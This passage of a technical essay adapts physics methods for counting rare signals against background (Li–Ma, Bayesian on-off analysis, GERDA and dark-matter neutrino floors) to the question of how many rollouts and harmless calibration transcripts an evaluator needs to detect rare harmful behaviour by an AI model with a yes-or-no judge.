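The prior for B has a smaller effect. A flat prior would give thresholds of twelve and eighteen. The Jeffreys prior, 1/√B, which is designed to give consistent answers whatever scale the rate is measured on, would give twelve and seventeen. The shape of the distribution for B matters too. Many particle physicists use a normal distribution, but Cousins and colleagues found that this consistently overstates significance because its upper tail is too short. Replacing the Gamma distribution with a normal one of the same mean and standard deviation would lower the discovery threshold from seventeen to fifteen.

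### How many harmless transcripts are enough

A larger calibration set brings the thresholds back down. The next table assumes the judge flags exactly 2 in 10,000 harmless transcripts each time.

| Harmless transcripts | False flags | Positives for evidence | Positives for discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 13 | 22 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| 40,000 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 9 | 13 |
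| 200,000 | 40 | 9 | 12 |

An evaluator therefore needs about ten times as many harmless transcripts as rollouts to get within one positive of the original thresholds, and twenty times as many to match them. If the transcripts come from a source that is almost entirely harmless, a person needs to read only the ones that the judge flags, about 40 in the largest set, because a rare harmful transcript that the judge misses hardly changes a total of 200,000.

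*Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty* (Canonero and Cowan, 2026) gives a quick way to see the effect of τ. For large counts and weak signals, the typical significance of a signal is about S / √(B + B/τ). The second term under the root is the variance of the background estimate. It increases the variance by 50% when τ is 2 and by 5% when τ is 20. The formula requires the expected off count to be large compared with B, and S to be small compared with B. Neither condition holds for eleven positives and four false flags, where the formula would understate how serious the uncertainty is.

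With a small set, the thresholds for the same judge could also vary widely depending on which transcripts the evaluator happened to use. If B is really 2, a set of 20,000 has a 9% chance of producing at most one false flag and a 5% chance of producing eight or more. One false flag would give thresholds of seven and eleven, while eight would give fifteen and twenty-two.

The 1/B prior fails when there are no false flags, because the posterior then concentrates entirely at B = 0 and a single positive would look like proof of a signal. A flat prior avoids this. It gives a Gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 2, the same distribution that one false flag gives under the 1/B prior, so the thresholds are again seven and eleven.

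Very small calibration sets, such as the 40 transcripts of Gupta and colleagues, can make a discovery impossible. If a judge flagged none of 40 harmless transcripts, and B had a flat prior, no number of positives in 10,000 rollouts could bring the probability of H below 49%. With so few transcripts, hundreds of false flags would still be quite plausible, and a signal of up to 20 could not be distinguished from them.

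### The likelihood ratio and the exact test

Most gamma-ray astronomers use a formula from Li and Ma (1983), in *Analysis Methods for Results in Gamma-Ray Astronomy*. It compares how well the data fit with and without a signal, each time choosing the values that fit best. For eleven positives and four false flags, the best fit without a signal has a B of 5, and the best fit with one has a B of 2 and an S of 9. The significance is the square root of twice the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

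Z = √{2 [n ln((1 + τ)n / (n + k)) + k ln((1 + τ)k / (τ(n + k)))]}

If there is no signal and the counts are large, Z is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Here Z is 3.16, so a harmless model would produce a result this extreme about 0.08% of the time.

The large-count assumption is doubtful here because the off count is only 4. Gillessen and Harney (2004), in *Significance in gamma-ray astronomy*, report that Li and Ma considered the normal approximation good when both counts are at least about 10. Canonero and Cowan apply a correction for small counts that lowers Z in this example to 3.14. They also have a correction for counts being whole numbers, but it has no unique version when there are two counts instead of one.

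An exact test avoids the approximation. The judge checked 30,000 transcripts, 10,000 of them from the evaluation, and flagged 15. If every flag is false, each had a one in three chance of coming from the evaluation. The probability that at least 11 of the 15 did is 0.18%, more than twice the Li–Ma figure. Cousins and colleagues recommend this test because its rate of false discoveries can't exceed the stated level. They also proved that it gives exactly the same answer as a partly Bayesian calculation, which averages the Poisson tail probability over the Gamma distribution for B obtained from a flat prior.

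Vianello ran a million simulated experiments for each of several backgrounds and found the exact test too cautious when the background was small. He preferred the Li–Ma formula in the cases he studied. In a safety evaluation, being too cautious about announcing a signal means missing more dangerous models, so the exact test isn't automatically the safer choice.

### Why 0.0007 and 0.008 can both be right

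Neither test gives the probability of H. Gillessen and Harney calculated a Bayesian posterior for the share of the total intensity that comes from the on region. Because they allowed only non-negative signals, almost any continuous posterior would give a probability of 1 that the signal is above zero. So they found the widest credible interval that still excludes zero, and used its probability as the probability that a source exists. For eleven positives and four false flags, about 0.05% of the posterior probability lies outside the interval.

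Nosek and Nosková (2016), in *On Bayesian analysis of on-off measurements*, used a simpler method. They gave the on and off rates separate priors and calculated the probability that the on rate, after adjusting for exposure, is no higher than the off rate. With a prior of 1/rate on each, the probability of "no excess" in the running example is 0.0007. The probability of H for the same data is 0.008, about twelve times as high.

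The two numbers measure different things. Nosek and Nosková's method allows the two rates to take any values, so the prior probability that they are exactly equal is zero. Caldwell and Kröninger's method gives exact equality a prior probability of one half.

The factor of twelve comes from how the two probabilities are calculated. With these priors, the probability of "no excess" happens to equal the probability that a harmless model produces eleven or more positives, averaged over the Gamma distribution for B, which is 0.069%. The probability of H depends instead on the probability of exactly eleven positives, which is 0.041% under H and 5% under not-H. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 0.008. The wide prior for S lowers the probability under not-H to 5%, and this Ockham factor is absent from the "no excess" calculation.

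An evaluator who used 0.0007 would pass the evidence threshold of 0.01 easily, whereas one who used 0.008 would only just pass. The thresholds were proposed for the probability of H, so that is the number to compare with them.

### Knoetig's formula and the replies to it

Knoetig raised this objection to Gillessen and Harney in 2014. He argued that they overstated the evidence for a source because they left out the simpler hypothesis that all the on counts are background. He credited the point to a 2005 textbook in which Gregory compared the two hypotheses, using a flat prior with a maximum signal as in the running example. Knoetig also disliked this prior because the answer depends on the chosen maximum.

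His own solution follows Caldwell and Kröninger's two steps but uses Jeffreys priors for the background and the signal. These priors have no upper limit and their total area is infinite, so the constant in front of each one is arbitrary. The constant cancels when we estimate the size of a signal, but when we compare two hypotheses, the ratio of the two priors' constants remains in the answer.

To fix the ratio, Knoetig imagined an experiment that records no counts in either region and assumed that it would leave the probability of H at one half. Ahnen (2015), in *On the On-Off Problem*, a later paper by the same author under a new surname, calls this the "minimal sample device". With it, the odds on H have an exact formula. In the notation used here, it is equivalent to

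odds on H = [2 arctan(√τ) / √π] × [τ^k / (1 + τ)^(n + k)] × Γ(n + k + ½) / [Γ(n + ½) Γ(k + ½) P₊]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. P₊ is the probability of an excess as Nosek and Nosková calculate it, but with Jeffreys priors, and it is very close to 1 for the counts that matter. The formula needs no maximum signal.

Casadei replied that counting nothing is different from making no measurement. A zero in the off region shows that the background is low. A zero in the on region makes a source less likely, so the probability of H should rise. Nosek and Nosková also rejected the assumption, arguing that the result of an empty experiment should depend on the two exposures.

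Casadei's point about the on region holds in the running example. A signal of size S adds no positives with probability e^(−S), whatever the background is. With a flat prior from 0 to 20, H therefore always has a probability of 95% after an evaluation with no positives, compared with the 50% that Knoetig assumed for an empty experiment.

But the disputed assumption makes little difference when deciding whether to claim a discovery. With four false flags in 20,000, Knoetig's formula gives thresholds of ten positives for evidence and sixteen for discovery, each one lower than with the flat prior. When Knoetig compared his formula with Gregory's at low counts, the two also mostly differed by no more than one count.

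Casadei also objected to using the Jeffreys rule for two unknown quantities, where it is known to behave badly. He averaged over the background first and then used a prior designed for the signal alone. He saw no need to compare hypotheses. He would estimate the signal directly and, if it looked substantial, check how often background alone would produce so many counts. Nosek and Nosková answered that such a check can't determine which hypothesis is more probable. Their own "no excess" probability can't determine how probable it is that every positive is a false flag, either.

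For eleven positives and four false flags in 20,000 harmless transcripts, the methods give these results:

| Method | Quantity calculated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gillessen and Harney | Probability outside the widest interval that excludes zero | 0.05% |
| Nosek and Nosková, 1/rate priors | Probability of no excess | 0.07% |
| Li and Ma | Chance of so extreme a result from a harmless model, approximate | 0.08% |
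| Casadei | Chance of 11 or more positives from a harmless model, averaged over B | 0.11% |
| Exact test | Chance of so uneven a split of the 15 flags | 0.18% |
| Knoetig | Probability of H | 0.29% |
| Caldwell and Kröninger, flat prior for S | Probability of H | 0.81% |

The same pattern appears in real data. All three of the later Bayesian papers analysed the same twelve gamma-ray bursts. For GRB 080607, telescopes recorded 4 counts, against about 1.8 expected from the off region. Knoetig put the probability of background alone at 21%, while Nosek and Nosková put the probability of no source at 8%. For GRB 080825C, telescopes recorded 15 counts against an expected 1.2, and both probabilities were below one in a billion. The choice of method matters for borderline counts, which are the ones an evaluator of rare behaviour is most likely to get.

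### Error rates in simulation

Babenov and Satunin (2026), in *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis*, used simulated data to compare several of these methods, namely the Li–Ma formula and the "no excess" probability under flat, Jeffreys and 1/rate priors. For each setting they simulated 100,000 runs and claimed a signal whenever a method gave a probability below 5%. A sound method should claim a signal in about 5% of runs that contain none.

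In the main test, the off exposure was five times the on exposure and the expected background ranged from 0 to 20. Li–Ma and the Jeffreys prior both kept the false-claim rate very close to 5% once the background was above about 2.5. The flat prior gave too many false claims, reaching 8% at backgrounds below 2, and the 1/rate prior gave too few. At a background of 20, the flat prior's rate was still about a fifth too high and the 1/rate prior's about a fifth too low.

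The flat and 1/rate priors remained inaccurate when Babenov and Satunin calibrated more thoroughly by increasing the off exposure while holding the background at 10. The case of a known background explains why. There, the "no excess" probability under a flat prior is the chance of getting *more* than n background counts. This leaves out n itself, so the data look too surprising. Under a 1/rate prior it is the chance of n or more, which is cautious because counts come in whole numbers. The Jeffreys prior gives a probability between the two.

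Li–Ma and the Jeffreys prior also failed to control the error rate when the expected background was below 0.5. In a run of 10,000 rollouts, that means a judge with a false-flag rate below 1 in 20,000. With so few expected counts, one extra count can make an unremarkable result significant, and no smooth formula approximates such jumps well. An evaluator with a judge this accurate therefore can't rely on these methods just because they work at higher backgrounds.

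Babenov and Satunin then added real signals at backgrounds of 2.5, 10 and 40 and counted how often each method missed them. The flat prior missed the fewest and the 1/rate prior the most, as expected from their rates of false claims. The "superiority" in the paper's title is real but small. The Jeffreys prior missed fewer signals than Li–Ma, by up to two percentage points at backgrounds of 2.5 and 10, and the advantage had almost gone by 40. Babenov and Satunin recommend the Jeffreys prior for backgrounds below 40.

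These results only indirectly support a discovery threshold of 0.0001. None of the four methods gives H its own prior probability, and results at a 5% level provide little evidence about behaviour far out in the tail. Cousins and colleagues cite a warning by the physicist Kyle Cranmer that averaging over a normal distribution for the background, which tends to be cautious at mild significance levels, can grossly overstate significance at five standard deviations. A method that made false claims at a rate of 0.0001 would make only about ten in 100,000 simulated runs, too few to measure the rate well.

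In their last test, Babenov and Satunin introduced overdispersion by replacing the Poisson background with one whose variance was (1 + κ) times its mean, at an expected background of 10. All the methods made more false claims once κ reached about 0.1, and their false-claim rate kept rising up to κ = 10, the largest value tested. A normal approximation suggests that doubling the variance (κ = 1) would raise a 5% error rate to about 12%.

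The damage is far worse at a strict threshold. If B is exactly 2 and false flags follow a Poisson distribution, a harmless model produces twelve or more positives about once in 730,000 runs. If the variance is twice the mean, as might happen when false flags cluster on a few prompts, it produces that many once in 585 runs. Counts with that much clustering follow the same distribution as Poisson counts whose background is estimated from only two false flags in 10,000 transcripts. An evaluator facing this clustering would therefore need twenty-two positives for a discovery, even if they knew the average number of false flags exactly.

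## How many rollouts and how many simulated runs

A discovery requires twelve positives, or seventeen when the false-flag rate is an estimate. The evaluator still has to work out how often a model must misbehave to be likely to produce that many. Before building a detector, physicists answer the same question by simulating the entire experiment many times.

### Simulating the whole evaluation

Caldwell and Kröninger call this an ensemble test. For a yes-or-no judge, it has five steps:

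1. Choose a true signal S₀ and a true background B₀, for example 8 and 2.
2. Draw the number of true positives from a Poisson distribution with mean S₀ and the number of false flags from one with mean B₀, and add them. If the false-flag rate is an estimate, draw the number of false flags in the calibration set as well.
3. Calculate the probability of H from these counts, exactly as in a real evaluation and without using S₀.
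4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and record the share of simulated runs that pass the discovery threshold.
5. Change S₀ and start again.

When S₀ is zero, the recorded share is the rate of false discoveries. The *discovery sensitivity* is the smallest true rate at which a stated share of runs, usually half, would pass the threshold. In *CUORE Sensitivity to 0νββ Decay*, Alduino, Alfonso and colleagues (2017) used bisection to find it for CUORE, a tellurium detector in Italy. They tried one half-life, checked whether more or fewer than half of the simulated runs passed, narrowed the range and repeated the process.

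Caldwell and Kröninger suggest simulating runs under assumptions that differ from those in the analysis, to see how much an error would matter. If the evaluator in the running example believes that B is exactly 2 when it is really 4, a harmless model produces twelve or more positives about once in 1,100 runs, instead of once in 730,000. The evaluator can also test the effect of false flags that cluster on a few prompts by drawing them from an overdispersed distribution.

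### The GERDA study

For GERDA, Caldwell and Kröninger combined their flat prior for the signal with a normal prior for the background. The background prior was cut off at zero and had a standard deviation of half its mean.

With 20.5 real decays and 10 background counts expected, more than 97% of the 1,000 simulated runs passed the discovery threshold. The estimated signal averaged 20.3 decays, close to the average of 20.4 that the runs actually contained. With no real decays, none of the runs passed.

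Half of the runs would pass at a half-life of 5 × 10²⁵ years, or about 8.2 expected decays. A much simpler calculation, which treats the background as known, gives the same answer. With 8.2 expected decays, physicists would expect about 8.7 counts in the 8.4 keV window around the line, which gives an even chance of reaching the nine needed. The 50% uncertainty in the background apparently made little difference for GERDA, because physicists could estimate the background from the counts outside the line, but an evaluator with a yes-or-no judge has no such counts.

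An experiment can exclude rarer decays than it can discover. In the simulated runs without a signal, GERDA could exclude half-lives below 13.5 × 10²⁵ years on average. This limit would have fallen to 6.0 × 10²⁵ years with ten times the background, and risen to only 18.5 × 10²⁵ years with a tenth of the background.

These forecasts depend on the assumed background and exposure. Agostini, Allardt and colleagues (2013), in *The background in the 0νββ experiment Gerda*, repeated the forecast for the experiment's first phase before they looked at the energies where the signal would appear. Their main dataset had 18 kilogram-years of data instead of 100, and the background was about 18 times the level Caldwell and Kröninger had assumed. They simulated 10,000 runs without a signal and expected a typical Bayesian limit of 1.7 × 10²⁵ years.

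### What 10,000 rollouts can detect

For a single count, an exact sum replaces the simulation. The probability of a discovery is the total Poisson probability of all the counts that pass:

P(discovery | S) = Σ P(n | B + S), summed over n ≥ 12

With a detection rate of 80%, this gives the following chances of discovery in the running example. The last column uses the threshold of seventeen, for a judge that flagged 4 of 20,000 harmless transcripts and whose true B is 2.

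| True harm rate | Expected true positives | Chance of discovery, known false-flag rate | Chance of discovery, estimated false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.004% | below 0.001% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 30% | 3% |
| 1 in 500 | 16 | 95% | 62% |
| 1 in 400 | 20 | 99% | 88% |

The chance of discovery reaches 50% at 9.7 expected true positives with the known rate and 14.7 with the estimated one. After adjusting for the detection rate, these correspond to harm rates of about 1 in 830 and 1 in 550. A run of this size would almost never discover a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 rollouts, even though most such runs would contain a harmful output.

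The figure of 14.7 is based on a calibration set that always contains exactly four false flags. If the simulation also draws a new calibration set for each run, the threshold varies with that set, and the chance of discovery at 14.7 is about 55%.

A looser threshold would help only a little. Alduino and colleagues required the probability of H to be below 0.0027, which is 27 times Caldwell and Kröninger's discovery threshold. In the running example with a known false-flag rate, the looser threshold would require ten positives instead of twelve and improve the sensitivity from 9.7 to 7.7 true positives.

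Because counts are whole numbers, adding rollouts can occasionally make a discovery less likely. At about 11,400 rollouts, the threshold with a known false-flag rate rises from twelve to thirteen. For a model that produces 10 true positives per 10,000 rollouts, this lowers the chance of discovery from about 72% to 62%. Further rollouts bring it back up. An evaluator can avoid this drop by checking the exact threshold before choosing the number of rollouts.

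*A Global Bayesian Analysis of Neutrino Mass Data* (Caldwell, Merle and colleagues, 2017) averaged the chance of discovery over what physicists already knew about neutrino masses. This gives a single probability that a planned experiment will detect the decay, assuming the decay exists. In the running example, averaging over the flat prior for S gives a 50% chance of discovery when the false-flag rate is known and 26% when it is estimated.

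But the flat prior may make the evaluation look better than it is, because it treats high harm rates as likely. The chance of discovery is only about 10% with the same threshold of twelve and a prior that gives equal weight to each factor of ten between 1 in a million and 1 in 400. Caldwell and colleagues found the same effect, where a flat prior on the lightest neutrino's mass gave a much larger probability of discovery than a prior flat in the logarithm of the mass.

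### How the number of rollouts grows

Let N be the number of rollouts, p the harm rate, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate. For rare behaviour, S is N × p × d and B is very nearly N × f.

If the judge never makes false flags, one positive is a discovery. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−S), which reaches 50% when S is 0.69. The required number of rollouts is therefore

N = 0.69 / (p × d)

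and it grows in proportion to 1/p. A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would need about 8,700 rollouts.

Real judges are unlikely to be that accurate. Agostini, Benato and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the discovery of matter creation with neutrinoless double-beta decay*, call an experiment background-free if its expected background is below 0.0027 counts, because a single count would then meet their field's usual standard for a discovery. The threshold of 0.0001 is much stricter. With the flat prior from 0 to 20, one positive in 10,000 rollouts would be a discovery only if the false-flag rate were below about 1 in 2 billion. If the false-flag rate were one in a million, an evaluator looking for a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would need four positives and about 45,000 rollouts.

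When the background is large, the number of false flags varies from run to run by about √B. A discovery requires a signal several times larger than this, so S must be at least z√B for some number z. Substituting for S and B gives

N = z² × f / (p × d)²

The required number of rollouts now grows as 1/p², so a harm rate ten times lower requires about a hundred times as many. For the thresholds used here, z is about 5.4 at a million rollouts and increases slowly with more rollouts, because a longer run makes the prior for S wider relative to the variation in the counts.

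The running example falls between these two cases. With a known false-flag rate of 2 in 10,000, an even chance of discovery requires:

| Harm rate | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98 million |

The first step takes 72 times as many rollouts and the second 107 times as many.

CUORE also has a large background, and its forecasts show similar diminishing returns. Alduino and colleagues calculated that running it twenty times as long, for five years instead of three months, would make the longest half-life it had an even chance of discovering only about five times longer.

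The formula also helps evaluators choose a judge's cut-off. When the background is large, halving the false-flag rate halves the number of rollouts needed, but halving the detection rate quadruples it. If a stricter cut-off halved the false-flag rate and reduced the detection rate from 80% to 50%, the evaluator would need about 28% more rollouts.

A second check on each positive, perhaps by a human reader, can reduce the number of rollouts needed by far more. If the check rejects 90% of false flags but also 10% of real ones, detecting a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 180,000 rollouts instead of 920,000.

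### The floor from an uncertain false-flag rate

These formulas assume that the evaluator knows the false-flag rate exactly. If the uncertainty in that rate never shrinks, no number of rollouts will be enough to detect harmful behaviour that occurs below a certain rate.

Physicists met this problem in searches for dark matter. They look for atomic nuclei knocked by hypothetical heavy particles, but neutrinos from the sun and the atmosphere knock nuclei in much the same way. According to *Dark matter astrophysical uncertainties and the neutrino floor* (2016), a detector could find an arbitrarily weak signal if physicists knew the neutrino rate perfectly. Because they don't, at long enough exposures they can't distinguish a weak signal from slightly more neutrinos than expected.

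*Can we overcome the neutrino floor at high masses?* (2020) explains that the background grows in proportion to the exposure, while its random variation grows only as the square root of the exposure. The random variation therefore shrinks as a fraction of the background, until it is less than the uncertainty in the background itself.

*Implication of neutrino backgrounds on the reach of next generation dark matter* (2013) puts this into a formula. If ξ is the relative uncertainty in the background, then

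smallest detectable rate ∝ √[(1 + ξ²B) / B]

This falls as 1/√B for small B and levels off at a floor of ξ for large B. The change happens around B = 1/ξ², which is 39 background counts for the 16% uncertainty assumed for the most important solar neutrinos. Halving the uncertainty would halve the floor and let the experiment run four times as long before reaching it.

In the running example, four false flags in the calibration set leave an uncertainty of 50%, so the change comes at only 4 expected false flags, or 20,000 rollouts. The next table gives the discovery sensitivity in true positives per 10,000 rollouts, with the corresponding harm rate in brackets. The prior odds are even. The maximum of the flat prior for S scales with the size of the run, from 20 for 10,000 rollouts to 200 for 100,000, so the range of harm rates stays the same.

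| Rollouts | False-flag rate known | Two harmless transcripts per rollout | 20,000 harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.7 (1 in 830) | 14.7 (1 in 550) | 14.7 (1 in 550) |
| 100,000 | 2.6 (1 in 3,100) | 3.4 (1 in 2,400) | 8.8 (1 in 910) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.77 (1 in 10,400) | 0.97 (1 in 8,300) | 8.1 (1 in 980) |
| Unlimited | no floor | no floor | 8.1 (1 in 990) |

If the calibration set stays at 20,000 transcripts, ten times as many rollouts improve the sensitivity only from 14.7 to 8.8, and the next 900,000 rollouts barely improve it further. Enlarging the calibration set along with the run keeps the sensitivity close to what it would be if the rate were known.

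With unlimited rollouts, the evaluator would know the exact rate of positives but not how many were false flags. The calibration set makes a false-flag rate of 4 or 5 per 10,000 unlikely but not impossible. A discovery requires about 10.1 positives per 10,000, and subtracting the true false-flag rate of 2 leaves the floor of 8.1.

Only better calibration can lower this floor. With 40 false flags in 200,000 harmless transcripts, the uncertainty in the false-positive rate is 16%, the same as for the solar neutrinos. The floor then drops to about 2 true positives per 10,000 rollouts, or a harm rate of 1 in 4,100. Lowering it to a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about a million harmless transcripts, even with unlimited rollouts.

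All of this assumes that the judge's false-flag rate is the same on the calibration set as in the evaluation.

Dark matter physicists can sometimes get past their floor. O'Hare (2021), in *Fog on the horizon*, prefers the term "neutrino fog" because the energies of the two kinds of collision are rarely distributed in exactly the same way, so enough counts would eventually separate them. For a xenon detector, however, getting through the fog across the range of particle masses he studied would take all the xenon in the atmosphere. If the two distributions are identical, the floor is permanent, as *Neutrinos as background and signal in searches using the Migdal effect* (2024) also finds.

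A yes-or-no judge puts a floor on the rate of harmful behaviour that an evaluation can detect, because it counts false flags and true positives equally. More rollouts can't lower this floor. If the evaluator keeps the judge's scores and knows how the scores of harmful rollouts differ from those of false flags, more rollouts could keep lowering the detectable rate, though slowly.

### How many simulated runs are enough

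Evaluators do not need simulation for a single count, but they usually do when the judge has several score levels, the prompts are clustered, or the rule for stopping early is complicated. The number of simulated runs then depends on which quantity they want to estimate.

If a fraction q of M simulated runs pass the threshold, the standard error of that fraction is √[q(1 − q)/M]. With 1,000 simulated runs and a 50% chance of discovery, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. In the running example with a known false-flag rate, an error of that size changes the discovery sensitivity by only 0.14 true positives, or about 1.4%.

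Physicists' experience is similar. The 2013 study of neutrino backgrounds used 500 simulated runs, which left a random scatter of 5% to 10% in its discovery limits. Alduino and colleagues chose 1,000 runs as the smallest number that gave 2% precision for CUORE's median discovery sensitivity. For exclusion limits, which required less computation per run, they used 100,000 runs and reduced the error to around 0.1%.

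A thousand simulated runs provide much less information about false discoveries. If the true rate of false discoveries were 0.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs. GERDA's result of no false discoveries in 1,000 runs therefore shows only that the rate was probably below 0.3%, thirty times the discovery threshold of 0.0001. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 runs without a false discovery. In the running example, the actual rate is about 1 in 730,000, and measuring it from an average of ten false discoveries would take over seven million runs.

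Simulation can also reveal mistakes in the analysis. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeat a test by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, using 20,000 simulated experiments under each of two hypotheses. Among experiments with posterior odds of about 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis should be true about 3.5 times as often as the other. An evaluator could run the same test by simulating equal numbers of harmless and harmful models, with the harmful ones drawn from the prior for S. If the odds didn't match, the code or the formula would contain an error.

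Odds that pass this test are correct on average over the models that the prior describes, but not necessarily for every harmful model. In the running example, twelve positives give odds of about 43,000 to 1 for a signal. If every harmful model had a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the same count would give odds of only 25 to 1, because such models almost never produce twelve positives either.

### A limit on false discoveries

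An evaluator with a known false-flag rate can also limit the rate of false discoveries without simulating anything. The Bayes factor for a signal, averaged over the counts that a harmless model produces, is always exactly 1:

Σₙ P(n | H) × [P(n | not-H) / P(n | H)] = Σₙ P(n | not-H) = 1

The probabilities under H cancel, and the probabilities of all possible counts under not-H add up to 1.

With even prior odds, a discovery requires a Bayes factor of at least 9,999. The average Bayes factor across harmless runs cannot exceed 1, but it would if more than 1 in 9,999 of them reached that value, even if all the others had a Bayes factor of zero. At most 1 in 9,999 harmless runs can therefore lead to a false discovery. By the same argument, at most 1 in 99 can lead to a false claim of evidence.

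The actual rates in the running example are much lower, about 1 in 730,000 for discovery and 1 in 4,200 for evidence. Most runs that pass do so by a wide margin, and many others have Bayes factors well above zero.

A badly chosen prior for S can make an evaluator miss real signals, but it can't raise false discoveries above 1 in 9,999 harmless models. That limit does depend on the prior odds of a signal. An evaluator who was already 99% sure of a signal would need a Bayes factor of only 101, and up to 1% of harmless models could then pass the discovery threshold.

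### Checking the results as they come in

Evaluators may want to check the positives during a run and stop as soon as the result is clear. If they repeat a conventional 5% significance test after every batch, their overall chance of a false alarm is more than 5% and grows with each check.

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, show that the limit of 1 in 9,999 still holds when the evaluator checks the Bayes factor repeatedly, if H specifies a single probability for every outcome, as it does with a known false-flag rate. Suppose the evaluator stops the first time the Bayes factor reaches 9,999, or at the end of the run if it never does. For a harmless model, the Bayes factor at the stopping point still averages 1, so by the same argument, at most 1 in 9,999 harmless models would ever reach 9,999.

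*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the idea through gambling. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against H in a game that is fair if H is true. In that case, no strategy gives more than a 1 in 9,999 chance of ever having 9,999 dollars, whenever the gambler decides to stop. Statisticians call winnings in such a game *e-values*, and the Bayes factor against a fully specified H is one of them.

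To stop a run early, the evaluator has to fix the prior for the harm rate before starting. With the running example's flat prior on harm rates up to 1 in 400, the discovery threshold is six positives after 1,000 rollouts, nine after 5,000 and twelve after 10,000. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 400 would have a 77% chance of producing at least nine positives in the first 5,000 rollouts, and stopping there would save the other 5,000. But if the evaluator used a flat prior for S from 0 to 20 each time they checked the results, the implied range of harm rates would shrink as the run went on, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

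Knoetig's formula has a similar problem because the constant that replaces the maximum signal depends on the ratio of harmless transcripts to rollouts. With a fixed calibration set, that ratio changes as rollouts are added, so the implied prior changes each time the results are checked. Hendriksen and colleagues warn that results from priors that depend on the sampling plan can't be interpreted when the stopping rule is chosen later.

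When the false-flag rate is estimated, the limit of 1 in 9,999 holds only on average over the prior for B, and some judges will exceed it. If the calibration set suggested 2 false flags per 10,000 but the true rate was 8, about 0.4% of harmless models would produce the seventeen positives needed for a discovery, nearly forty times the limit. More rollouts can increase this error. With the same calibration set and unlimited rollouts, a harmless model would be certain to reach the discovery threshold if the true false-flag rate was above 10.1 per 10,000.

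Hendriksen and colleagues consider average guarantees too weak for high-stakes decisions, since most researchers choose their priors partly for convenience. An evaluator can instead assume a high false-flag rate rather than average over the possible rates. After four false flags in 20,000 transcripts, there is only a 1% probability that B is above 5. Fixing B at 5, with a flat prior for S from 0 to 20, gives a discovery threshold of eighteen positives, only one more than averaging gives. The limit of 1 in 9,999 then holds for every judge with a false-flag rate of up to 5 in 10,000, and it also holds for repeated looks if the priors stay fixed.

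The same mathematics lets an evaluator choose new prompts based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values to control false alarms while testers search for failures and stop when they like. In the method described here, the assumed false-flag rate would have to be high enough to cover any prompts the testers chose, including those where the judge is unusually likely to raise a false flag. A discovery would then show that the model sometimes produces harmful outputs, but the number of positives would no longer measure how often it does so on the original mix of prompts.

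## How physicists set thresholds and what happened

No experiment has confirmed neutrinoless double beta decay, so no one has been able to test Caldwell and Kröninger's discovery threshold on a confirmed signal. But the field has had one disputed claim of a detection and several searches that found no signal, all with real rather than simulated backgrounds.

### A claimed discovery

In the 1990s, the Heidelberg–Moscow experiment looked for the decay with germanium detectors at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. The collaboration found no signal and concluded that the half-life was longer than 1.9 × 10²⁵ years. In 2001, part of the group published a claim to have seen the decay, with a half-life later given as 1.19 × 10²⁵ years. *Neutrinoless Double Beta Decay with Germanium Detectors* (D'Andrea, Di Marco and colleagues, 2021) reports that many physicists strongly criticised the claim and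 that the first phase of GERDA eventually clarified the matter.

*Results on neutrinoless double beta decay from GERDA Phase I* (Macolino, 2013) describes the test. GERDA's physicists reused some of the Heidelberg–Moscow detectors and hid the counts near 2,039 keV from themselves while they developed their methods. They uncovered the outer part of the hidden region first. In the main dataset, their two background models predicted 8.6 and 10.3 counts there, and they found 13. The probability of a count at least that high was about 10% under the first model and 24% under the second, so the result wasn't strong evidence against either. An evaluator could do something similar by first counting false flags on prompts that can't elicit the behaviour.

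If the claim was right, GERDA should have recorded 5.9 real decays and 2.0 background counts in a narrow window around the line. It recorded three counts in total. The Bayes factor for the claim against background alone was 0.024, so the data were about 40 times more probable if all three counts were background than if the claim was right.

The number of counts provides only part of this evidence. On its own it gives

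P(3 | 7.9) / P(3 | 2.0) = (7.9 / 2.0)³ × e^(−5.9) = 0.17

The energies of the counts strengthen the result. None of the three was within one standard deviation of the line, where about two-thirds of real decays should fall. Simply treating the inner and outer halves of the window separately lowers the factor to about 0.05.

GERDA could test the claim with so few counts because the claim predicted a specific number of decays. In the running example, three positives give H a probability of 81% if the signal could be anything from 0 to 20. But suppose another team had reported a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, which would add eight expected true positives. With even odds between that claim and H, the same three positives would raise the probability of H to 96%.

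The claimants also published a second half-life, 2.23 × 10²⁵ years, from a more sophisticated analysis in which other physicists found inconsistencies. At that half-life, the expected number of decays in GERDA would be only about 3.1, and the count alone would give a Bayes factor of about 0.7, which is hardly any evidence. GERDA's lower limit at the time, 2.1 × 10²⁵ years, was slightly too low to exclude that half-life.

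With even prior odds, GERDA's factor of 0.024 leaves the original claim with a probability of 2.3%. If we apply the thresholds to the claim instead of to H, this doesn't pass even the evidence threshold. Adding Heidelberg–Moscow and another germanium experiment, IGEX, lowers the factor to 0.0002, which passes the evidence threshold but not the discovery threshold. Combining GERDA with two xenon experiments gives 0.0022, even with the most cautious nuclear calculation for comparing germanium and xenon. Physicists evidently stopped believing the claim without requiring a discovery-level result against it.

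### GERDA's final result and LEGEND-200

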